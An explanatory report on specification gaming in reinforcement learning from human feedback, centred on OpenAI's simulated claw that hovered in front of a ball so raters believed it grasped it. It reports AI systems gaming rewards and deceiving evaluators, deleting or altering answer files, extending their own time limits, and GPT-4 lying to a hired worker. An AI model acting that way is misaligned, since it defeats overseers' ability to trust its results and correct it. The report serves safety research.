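# Specification gaming in training from human feedback: the grasping claw and raters' factual errors

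## How training from human feedback works and what it means to game it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Human raters compare samples of what a system does and pick the ones they prefer. A second program learns to predict the raters' choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that this program scores highly. Developers first used RLHF at scale on simulated robots and video games, and later on language models. It became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

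Raters can reward only what looks good to them, and behaviour sometimes looks good without being good. Training on their judgements is therefore open to specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their example is a student who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework but learns nothing.

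### Policies, rewards and the trouble with writing rewards by hand

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a higher score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The rule that links the reading to the action is the policy. More precisely, a policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The reward is a number that scores the result, in this case 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At the start the policy is close to random and the temperature swings. A learning algorithm then changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After many attempts, the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

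The algorithm works out how to heat a room on its own, but someone has to write the reward. This takes one line for a thermostat, while for many other tasks it is unclear what to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple formula that roughly captures "clean table" will often satisfy the formula without doing what its owner wanted.

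Judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it, as Krakovna and colleagues note, and this is the main reason for using raters. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), training a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand, and the resulting flip worked but was less elegant. This is weak evidence that feedback works better than formulas in general, because it involves only one robot and elegance was judged by eye. But the backflip is a good example of a task that people can easily judge even though few could define it in an equation.

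### The feedback loop

Raters cannot score everything a system does during training. The backflip took an hour of human time, in which the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, and harder tasks need thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, called the reward model, to score behavior in the rater's place.

1. The current policy acts, and the software selects two samples of its behaviour, A and B. In the 2017 experiments these were video clips of one to two seconds.
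2. A rater looks at both and picks the better one. The rater may also call them equal, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
3. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the choices that raters have made so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score.
5. The changed policy produces new samples, and the loop starts again.

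Raters compare samples instead of scoring them out of ten because Christiano and colleagues found that people are far more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Returning to step 1 during training lets raters rank unwanted behaviour lower once it appears. When the team gathered all its labels at the beginning of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies.

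Step 3 needs a rule for turning choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If raters prefer A to B at a rate p, the gap between the two scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). A 90% preference therefore corresponds to a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, and a 99% preference to about 4.6. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

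To fit the scores, training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the raters' choices. For each comparison it is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training lowers its average over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead of B by 2.2. The loss is about 0.11 when a rater picks A and 2.30 when a rater picks B. If raters really do pick A nine times in ten, a gap of ln 9 gives the lowest average: a wider one would save a little on the nine comparisons and lose more on the tenth.

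So the scores measure the log odds of a rater's choice. The formula does not include whether the chosen behaviour was actually good. Christiano and colleagues made one allowance for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps any predicted preference below 95%. This is a reasonable way to treat random errors, which do not depend on the behaviour shown and average out over many labels. It does not correct systematic errors, where raters repeatedly favour a kind of behaviour they should mark down. A systematic error affects the scores exactly as a sound preference would, and collecting more labels from the same raters in the same way only makes the estimate of that error more precise.

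### Language models and the KL penalty

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for chatbots. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's text-prediction model, and tuned it on sample answers written by contractors. Raters then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so one ranking gave the reward model up to 36 pairs to learn from. The last step was reinforcement learning. In this version, the "situation" is a prompt x, the "action" is a complete answer y, and one score covers the whole answer. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which reflects both differences of taste and mistakes of both kinds.

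The training objective has a second term:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

In this formula, p is the policy under training and p₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) over the new policy's answers, and it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used such a penalty. It is there because the reward model was trained only on labels for answers roughly like the starting model's, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves further away.

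One can solve this objective exactly on paper. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), and Z(x) rescales the results to add up to one. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how much a modest bias among raters can affect the trained model. In an invented example, the starting model gives a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong but more persuasive one 10% of the time, and raters prefer the wrong one in nine comparisons out of ten. The wrong answer's score is then higher by ln 9.

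| β | Factor by which the odds of the wrong answer grow | Final share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 81 | 90% |
| 0.1 | about 3.5 billion | almost 100% |

A large β limits the damage, but it would limit an improvement of the same size just as much, because the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from its starting point.

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for r and trained the policy directly on the raters' choices, with no separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, is simpler to run, but it fits the same Bradley-Terry model to the same labels, so the raters' systematic errors still affect the policy.

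### Human raters in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes three methods that developers apply after a language model's initial training on text. They train the model on example answers to follow instructions. They use RLHF and related methods largely for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. And they run further reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. This last method takes a growing share of computing power. Developers also replace many human raters with AI models that judge answers.

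Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that none of these substitutes closes the gap between what the training rewards and what the developers want. An AI judge has its own blind spots, and a check on the final answer rewards a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is made up. That seems right, although the substitutes change which errors matter. A rater's arithmetic mistake does little harm where a program checks the sum. Human judgement matters most where no such program exists, which is also where mistaken judgements are hardest to catch.

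### Three rewards

Much of the confusion about gaming in RLHF goes away once one separates three quantities that all go by the name of reward.

The true reward is what the designers want, such as a correct answer. The rater reward is what raters approve when they look at an answer. The training reward is the number that optimisation increases, usually the reward model's output.

Rater reward differs from true reward when raters approve of something they should have rejected, as they did with a simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the instructions to raters cause the difference. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Such a difference need not ruin the result. On tasks where the answer should be based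 only on a supplied text, the trained models still made things up less often than GPT-3 did, 21% of the time compared with 41%.

Rater reward and training reward differ when the reward model gives a high score to behaviour that raters would reject if they saw it. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from errors made by the raters themselves. In principle, showing the suspicious behaviour to the raters is a simple way to tell which has occurred. If they reject it, the reward model was wrong, and adding their verdict to the training data will help to correct it. If they approve it, the raters are at fault and need a better view, more knowledge or more time.

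### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is specification gaming in reinforcement learning. The training reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. The idea behind it is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach because its designer noticed that cleaner offices use more of it. The correlation between bleach use and cleanliness no longer holds once the robot starts pouring bleach down the drain to earn reward.

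Authors define gaming differently, so they count different cases. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but its reward covers only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. The test is so strict that, if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a stand-in passes only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Hackability in this sense means that optimisation could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how likely that is.

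In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find this too strict to be useful. They require a stand-in to correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some starting policy, and they count optimisation as reward hacking only when it leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. The first condition rules out absurd cases, such as a designer who rewards the exact opposite of the goal. But the second excludes a policy that improves and then loses half the gain while its training reward keeps climbing, which seems worth counting as reward hacking in RLHF.

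The LessWrong post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people use the term both for exploiting a flawed reward during training and for cheating on a task that a user sets in a prompt, such as passing a software test without solving the problem. A model that learns to flatter its raters is exploiting a flawed reward, but it isn't cheating on a task set by a user. Cheating on such a task can have causes other than a flawed training reward, so seeing a finished model cheat is not enough to tell how it came to do so.

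The report next covers DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples, most of which involve no human rater. It then turns to problems that depend on human error: the claw, the limits of what raters can see, false answers that raters took to be true, and answers that repeat raters' own opinions back to them. After that come exploitation of the reward model, the disputed evidence on whether feedback training makes language models better at misleading their evaluators, and the proposed repairs.

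## DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples

Specification gaming is older than training from human feedback, and in most known cases the reward was a formula someone wrote by hand. The best-known collection is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, set up in April 2018. In *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), Krakovna merged several lists and invited readers to submit more examples. The spreadsheet had 30 entries at first and around 60 two years later, when Krakovna and colleagues published the DeepMind post on the causes of such behaviour.

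Krakovna decides which examples to include. She accepts only clear hacks, which excludes solutions that are merely poor and surprising ones that do what the designer wanted. Cases of goal misgeneralisation have a separate list. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, use this term for a system whose abilities carry over to new situations while its goal does not. For instance, a game-playing program that always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level might learn to run to the right, and later run past a coin placed elsewhere. The reward for collecting coins was correct, so there was no loophole to exploit.

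An April 2024 copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. The oldest concern Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that won a fleet-building game by spending its whole budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. The newest dates from 2021. More than a third of the entries come from evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best of many candidates and vary them at random, and only one involves a language model.

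### Where specifications go wrong

One cause of specification gaming is badly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping gives a system rewards for steps towards a goal, because it may reach the goal itself too rarely to learn from. The standard example is CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course and score points by hitting targets on the way. OpenAI trained a policy on the score and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of such stories, quotes OpenAI's account of the result. The boat circled in an isolated lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

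Shaping does not have to change which policy is best. It is safe if it is "potential-based", which means that the designer gives each situation s a value Φ(s), such as the distance already covered along the track, and pays only for changes in that value. Leaving aside the discount that reinforcement learning usually applies to later rewards, a move from s to s′ earns

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If a boat loses all the reward it gained when it returns to its starting point, circling gives it no net reward. Points for targets that reappear do reward circling, because the boat can collect them again on every lap. The reward for a simulated bicycle from 1998, also on Krakovna's list, had the same flaw in a simpler form. The bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

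Calling the boat's points a shaping reward is slightly imprecise, since they were the game's own score and nobody added them to help a machine learn. Dharna and colleagues make the more useful point that the reward can't be judged separately from the course. The same score would probably not have produced the circling if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon.

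A reward for the final outcome can also omit a necessary condition. In a 2017 experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks is fairly difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over, which left its bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition is obvious once stated but easy to forget. Another example on the list, an automatic program-repair tool, exploited an even more obvious omission. The tool had to fix a sorting program, but the test checked only that the output was in sorted order, so the tool produced a program that always returned an empty list.

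A reward learned from human feedback, rather than written by hand, includes the raters' mistakes. For example, raters thought a claw was grasping a ball when it was only hovering between the ball and the camera.

Other systems exploit bugs in a simulator. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, helped by forces that the physics software generated when one leg passed into the other. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such failures are relevant to the real world, even though its physics has no bugs, because the underlying fault is a false assumption about the environment, and designers make those about real environments too. For example, a system that manages traffic might exploit a security hole in the road network's software that its designers never considered.

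The traffic case is hypothetical, but the list also has a real one from 2002. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit as an oscillator, which should produce a steady wave at 25,000 cycles per second. They had removed the capacitors that normally keep such a circuit in time. According to Dharna and colleagues, the winning circuit had a near-perfect score but did not oscillate stably. It was a radio receiver that used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough to score well over the two-thousandths of a second that the test measured.

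The last cause is reward tampering, where the system changes the reward itself or whatever it depends on. Every specification exists physically, as a file on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and a system that acts in the real world may be able to change it. Krakovna and colleagues give only imagined examples, such as a navigation service that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. But their list already contained something close to a real example. The same program-repair tool had to make a program's output match a trusted answer stored in a file. It deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the comparison found no difference.

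### Move 37

Whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on the goal. If researchers use Atari games only to test learning algorithms, a policy that exploits a loophole is a good sign, because the algorithm has found a way to get a high score. The loophole is a problem when people want the task itself done, such as stacking blocks.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same ingenuity produces both gaming and real discoveries. Their example of a discovery is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, explains in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn to play this kind of move, a shoulder hit, only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Spectators thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win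 the game and has since become part of human play.

In both cases, a search for high reward found something that no human had suggested. Nobody doubts that Move 37 was a good move, because the rules of Go define winning completely and AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win. Elsewhere the two kinds of surprise lie on a spectrum, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". The reward can't distinguish them, since it is high either way. The only way to tell is to ask the designers what they meant, and they may not have thought about it beforehand.

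Dharna and colleagues describe a fusion experiment that belongs near the middle of this spectrum. Researchers trained a policy to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the plasma physicists on the project had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again. The policy did complete the stated task, but the reward omitted a rule so obvious to the physicists that nobody had written it down.

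### Why better algorithms may make it worse

Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve. If a reward is slightly wrong but exploiting the error takes intricate behaviour, a weak algorithm will miss the exploit and learn something close to the intended solution, while a strong one will find it. An unchanged reward can therefore work well for years and then fail when a stronger algorithm is trained on it.

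One example comes from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Researchers trained a policy to find a character called the Oracle, who is several levels down, and gave it an additional reward for what a language model rated as progress in the game. Dharna and colleagues report that the policy succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but without ever leaving the first level. It killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate and see monsters constantly change appearance. Eventually a monster next to the character looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored the game more thoroughly, but they did not test this.

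More skill can also remove an incentive to cheat. In the building game Minecraft, OpenAI's policy learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, which the reward counted as success. The item was useless, so the policy could not build better tools. A version that started from a model trained on the opening minutes of human games was more likely to craft real items and did not get stuck this way. Once a policy regularly earns the larger rewards that require real tools, making fake ones loses it more reward than it gains. So the argument of Krakovna and colleagues applies best to loopholes that give more reward than the real task, as the lagoon did.

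*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some systematic evidence from language models. The researchers built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to answer questions stored in files, but one file is empty, and the model knows that the checker tests little more than the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, summarised an article that did not exist. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The rise was much larger in coding settings, which resemble much of the training, than elsewhere. Part of the rise has the cause that Krakovna and colleagues predicted: the earlier models often could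 not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Letting a model reason for longer had only a weak effect, and its direction varied between settings.

### What a list of anecdotes can prove

Krakovna makes a fair case for keeping a list. Someone shown a single example of gaming can reply that the designer should have closed the loophole, but this reply is less convincing after fifty examples, each with a different loophole that looked obvious only afterwards. The list shows that gaming happens across very different algorithms and tasks, in physical hardware as well as in simulation.

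The list can't be used to estimate how often gaming happens. Researchers whose robot learned to walk normally have nothing to submit, and nobody counts those cases. The spreadsheet has columns for a description, a video and a source but none for how many training runs showed the behaviour. One entry, on a simulated game of hide-and-seek, mentions that an exploit appeared only "in rare cases", but most give no indication of frequency.

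*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026 with Krakovna among its authors, improves on the list in some respects. It tells 26 anecdotes at length, many in the words of the researchers involved, and classes 16 as new, though some of these add new details to a published case. It also checks existing stories against the record. For example, news reports in 2023 said that OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The model came up with the lie itself, but researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and operated the browser.

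The selection is no less biased, however. The call for submissions, which Dharna and colleagues reprint, asked for stories in which AI "surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. The collection is also not independent of Krakovna's list, since six of its 26 anecdotes, including the boat and the claw, were already in the 2024 copy of the spreadsheet. Some of the 26 are successes, such as Move 37.

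Estimating how often models game specifications requires a fixed set of tasks on which every outcome is counted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used eight such settings and found that every leading model they tested gamed most of them at least some of the time. But they designed each setting to contain a loophole, so their figures show how often models exploit an available loophole, and ordinary tasks may contain fewer. The rate also depends heavily on how the tasks are designed. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test built from 154 hard programming problems, at least nine problems had faulty checks that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem's own rules. Models cheated far more often on these problems, some of which were practically impossible to pass honestly. It also matters whether anyone told the model to cheat. *RH-Detect* (2026), which merges cases from eleven public sources,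 records this for each case.

### Language models in the newer collection

*AI Finds A Way* adds the most on language models, which the 2024 spreadsheet barely covers. In one anecdote, a language model wrote programming puzzles meant to exercise particular skills, and a second model read each puzzle and labelled the skills it required. The aim was to fill an archive with every combination of skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started writing simple programs headed by a comment that listed impressive skills unrelated to the code. The second model copied its labels from the comment, so the archive filled up and looked diverse although the puzzles were not. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model, so it had to judge the code itself.

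Dharna and colleagues call this deception, which may be too strong. The researchers had asked for specific skills in the prompt, and a model could repeat them in a comment without intending to mislead, though the effect on the archive was the same regardless of intent.

Models that write and run code have more ways to interfere with their own evaluation. FunSearch, a DeepMind system that searches for mathematical results by writing programs, located the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. The 2020 post described this kind of reward tampering only as a hypothetical. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities that runs its own experiments, hit a two-hour time limit and edited its code to raise the limit to four hours.

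Dharna and colleagues conclude from such stories that language models "supercharge" the older failures. The stories show that knowledge of language and code opens up new loopholes, but they can't establish that gaming has become more common, because almost none of them compares a language model with a less capable system on the same task.

### The entries that depend on human judgement

Six of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* involve a reward learned from people's judgements. Four describe video games in which the reward model rewarded behaviour that only resembled success. In a fifth, from OpenAI's early work on language models, a programming mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the model produced obscene text in natural language instead of nonsense. The sixth, the grasping claw, is the only entry in which people misjudged what they saw.

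This makes the claw a different kind of problem from the boat or the Lego block. Someone who studied the boat's reward and a map of the course could have predicted that circling would score well. The Lego formula depends only on the block's bottom face, and the reversed sign was visible in the program. The code behind the claw's reward contains no such mistake, and it doesn't show that the raters saw the scene from a single angle and could not judge depth. Inspecting the trained reward model would not help much either, because a perfect copy of the raters' judgement would approve of the same false grasp. To find the error, someone has to check what the claw was actually doing, for example by looking at it from the side.

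## The simulated claw that only seemed to grasp the ball

The claw was a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while human raters judged its attempts on a screen. Instead, the policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and the raters approved. Later accounts usually describe the hand and object as a claw and a ball.

### What OpenAI published

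The only first-hand account is one paragraph and a short animation in OpenAI's post of 13 June 2017, which also introduced the backflip. OpenAI warned that its method can produce policies that "trick the evaluators", and gave the example of a robot that blocked the camera's view of an object with its manipulator and so "only appeared to be grasping it". To fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. The text mentions neither a claw nor a ball. The ball appears in the animation, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as showing a simulated robotic hand near a yellow sphere on a platform.

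OpenAI did not publish the number of labels, raters or training runs, so outsiders can't tell whether the claw did this once or every time. It also did not say who the raters were. In the same project, contractors judged most of the standard tasks, but the researchers judged new behaviours such as the backflip. If the researchers also judged the claw, then people who knew the system well were fooled.

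Krakovna and colleagues credit the example to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and Dharna and colleagues cite that paper alongside the post. But the paper contains no grasping task. Its simulated robots hop, walk, swim, run and balance pendulums. The task closest to grasping requires an arm to bring a green dot close to a red one. The appendices reprint the instructions given to raters for each task, and none are about grasping.

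*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) correctly credits the post and describes a claw that was supposed to grab a ball and "mistakenly received high reward from human supervisors". That wording is slightly loose, because in OpenAI's method people only make comparisons and the reward model produces the reward. Dharna and colleagues add that the raters watched from a single perspective and that the policy never learned the fine motor skills for handling objects. Both details are reasonable readings of OpenAI's paragraph, but Dharna and colleagues list only the post as a source for this story, so the later accounts add no independent evidence.

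The claw attracted little notice at the time. DeepMind's own post about the project, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), appeared a day before OpenAI's and did not mention the claw. Its example of reward hacking was the Pong policy with its endless rallies. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), published the same day as OpenAI's post, quoted OpenAI's warning that the method is only as good as the rater's intuition about what looks correct, but left out the claw example that followed.

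### From the picture to the policy

OpenAI described only the result, but most of the steps that led to it follow from how cameras and the training method work.

A camera turns a solid scene into a flat picture. A point at sideways position x, height y and distance z from the lens appears in the picture at

(f · x / z, f · y / z)

where f is a constant that depends on the lens. Halving x, y and z together changes nothing, so a point halfway along the line from the lens to the ball lands on exactly the same spot in the picture as the ball. A hand anywhere along that line will cover the ball. The picture still holds some information about depth, since a hand at half the distance looks twice as large. But raters can use this only if they know how large the hand ought to look, and a bare simulated scene offers little to compare it with.

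The rater therefore sees fingers over a ball and mistakes this for a grasp. When comparing this clip with one where the hand is nowhere near the ball, the rater picks the one where the hand hovers over it. The reward model then learns to give hovering a high score.

OpenAI did not say what information the claw's reward model received. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari games, the reward model received screen images, while in their robot tasks it received numerical features of the simulation. If the claw's reward model worked from the raters' picture, it could not distinguish a hover from a grasp any better than they could. If it received the positions of the hand and the ball, it had enough information to detect a hover, but the raters labeled both hovers and grasps as successes, so better sensors for the reward model would not have solved the problem.

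Hovering was also easier to learn than grasping. The hand only has to reach one of many positions along the line of sight and stay there, whereas grasping requires it to reach the ball without knocking it away, put its fingers around the ball and close them firmly enough. A hand that moves at random early in training will probably cross the line of sight long before it grasps anything. Each crossing gets a higher score, and reinforcement learning makes the movements that led to it more likely.

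### An invented example

OpenAI published no scores, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose raters prefer a hover to a miss 90% of the time and cannot tell a hover from a grasp. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference means a gap of about 2.2 between two scores. Setting the score of a miss at 0 gives

r(miss) = 0, r(hover) = r(grasp) = 2.2

Early in training, an attempt to grasp the ball succeeds perhaps 20% of the time and otherwise counts as a miss, so its average score is 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44, while hovering earns 2.2 every time.

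Now suppose the researchers add depth cues that let raters see that a hover is a miss. Raters then have no preference between a hover and any other miss, and the score of a hover falls to 0.

| Behaviour | How often the hand really holds the ball | Average score without depth cues | Average score with depth cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | never | 0 | 0 |
| Hover | never | 2.2 | 0 |
| Clumsy attempt to grasp | 20% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
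| Skilled attempt to grasp | 90% | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Without the cues, even a skilled policy scores less by grasping than by hovering, because grasping sometimes fails, while hovering always passes for a real grasp and earns the full reward. Perfect grasping would only match the score for hovering, so practice can't make honest grasping the better option. In contrast, the Minecraft policy that made useless items appear in its inventory could earn larger rewards through greater skill than through the trick. With the cues, grasping scores higher than hovering at any success rate above zero.

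The example treats each attempt as a single clip and ignores everything else that might affect a rater's choice, such as how smoothly the hand moves. But the ranking doesn't depend on the 90% figure, because any preference for hovers over misses gives the same order as long as raters cannot tell a hover from a grasp.

### What raters saw and which buttons they had

Christiano and colleagues published the rating conditions for their other tasks, and the claw's raters may have worked under similar ones. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Each experiment required between half an hour and five hours of their work.

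Such short clips could well help a false grasp pass. If the hand moved away and the ball stayed where it was, the rater would see that the hand had not been holding it, but a clip of a second or so may end before that happens. Longer clips would not reliably fix this, because a policy can learn to keep the hand still.

Raters had four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. The software discards any pair marked "can't tell", which helps when the rater notices that something is missing. In one task a robot had to balance a pendulum, and the instructions told raters to expect many "can't tells" because the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen. But when a hand is in front of a ball, the rater sees what looks like a complete scene with a successful grasp, and has no reason to press "can't tell".

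The instructions also told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This sensible advice doesn't help a rater who mistakes a hover for a grasp, because they believe they witnessed a grasp.

Christiano and colleagues did account for one thing raters can't see. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, and the researchers removed this penalty because torques are not directly visible in a video. It is obvious that a video doesn't show torque, but a mistake about depth is easier to miss because people judge depth in pictures all the time and are usually right.

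### Random and systematic error

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, 10% of the total, has a simple effect on the labels. If raters who pay attention prefer A to B at a rate p, the rate in the data is

0.9p + 0.05

A 90% preference shows up as 86% and a 60% preference as 59%, while an even split stays even. The formula is the same as 0.5 + 0.9(p − 0.5), so random answers pull every preference a tenth of the way towards one half, and the behaviour that attentive raters prefer still wins. Because the reward model accounts for these random answers, it can recover the original gap of 2.2 from a rate of 86%.

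Random errors mainly increase the number of labels that training needs. Christiano and colleagues compared human raters with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. In the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's. In the Atari games, human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. The researchers suggest that this may be due to human error, disagreement between contractors or an uneven pace of labelling. The estimates are rough because each robot task had only one run with human raters, but they fit the idea that ordinary mistakes slow training without changing its direction.

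The mistake about the claw is systematic: it occurs whenever the hand is in line with the ball, and it always favours hovering. Suppose raters should prefer a real grasp to a hover 90% of the time, but they can't tell the two apart, so they choose each half the time. The measured preference will typically be within about five percentage points of 50% after 100 comparisons and within about half a point after 10,000, which is still far from 90%.

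Taking a vote among raters doesn't help either, because people who look at the same misleading picture tend to make the same mistake. If three raters each pick the better clip 86% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time. But when the same picture misleads all three, their unanimous vote makes the wrong label look more reliable.

The method's way of choosing clips has a similar weakness. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and sent raters the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This is a good way to find behaviour that the labels don't yet cover, but a poor way to find an illusion that fools raters consistently, because reward models trained on the same mistaken labels will tend to give hovering high scores.

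### Why continued feedback did not correct the claw

Leike and colleagues present continued feedback during training as a safety feature because a person "can spot and correct any undesired behaviours". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training from human feedback, makes the same argument about policies that exploit errors in the reward model.

Jan Leike, who led DeepMind's agent alignment team, described an example from the Atari game Hero in the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The player scores points by shooting spiders. One policy learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around, so the shot went the other way. The reward model scored this as though the shot was about to hit, and the policy repeated the trick for more reward. A person who watches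 the clip can see that the spider survives, and a few new labels will correct the reward model.

New labels would have reinforced the claw's error, because as the policy hovered more often, the raters would have seen more clips of hovering and approved of those too. Unlike the spider trick, which exploited a gap between the reward model's predictions and the raters' judgments, the claw's failure could occur even if the reward model predicted those judgments perfectly. Continued feedback therefore helps only if the raters can see the failure.

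### The white lines

The fix changed what raters saw without changing the learning algorithm. OpenAI did not explain exactly how the white lines worked, but lines at known positions help viewers judge how far away other things are. Once raters can see that the hand is well in front of the ball, they stop preferring a hover to a miss, so new labels no longer reward hovering.

OpenAI reported that the lines "addressed this particular problem" but gave no success rate for the policy afterwards. Such a repair could easily be incomplete, because some raters might still misjudge depth and labels from before the repair might still be in the training data. In the invented example, suppose the illusion affects half of all comparisons between a hover and a miss. Raters then prefer the hover 90% of the time in one half and 50% in the other, or 70% overall. This gives hovering a score of about 0.85,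 almost twice the 0.44 for a clumsy attempt to grasp. The clumsy attempt scores higher only if the illusion affects less than about 27% of the comparisons. If attempts succeed half the time, the limit rises to about 62%, but a policy that only hovers gets no practice at grasping.

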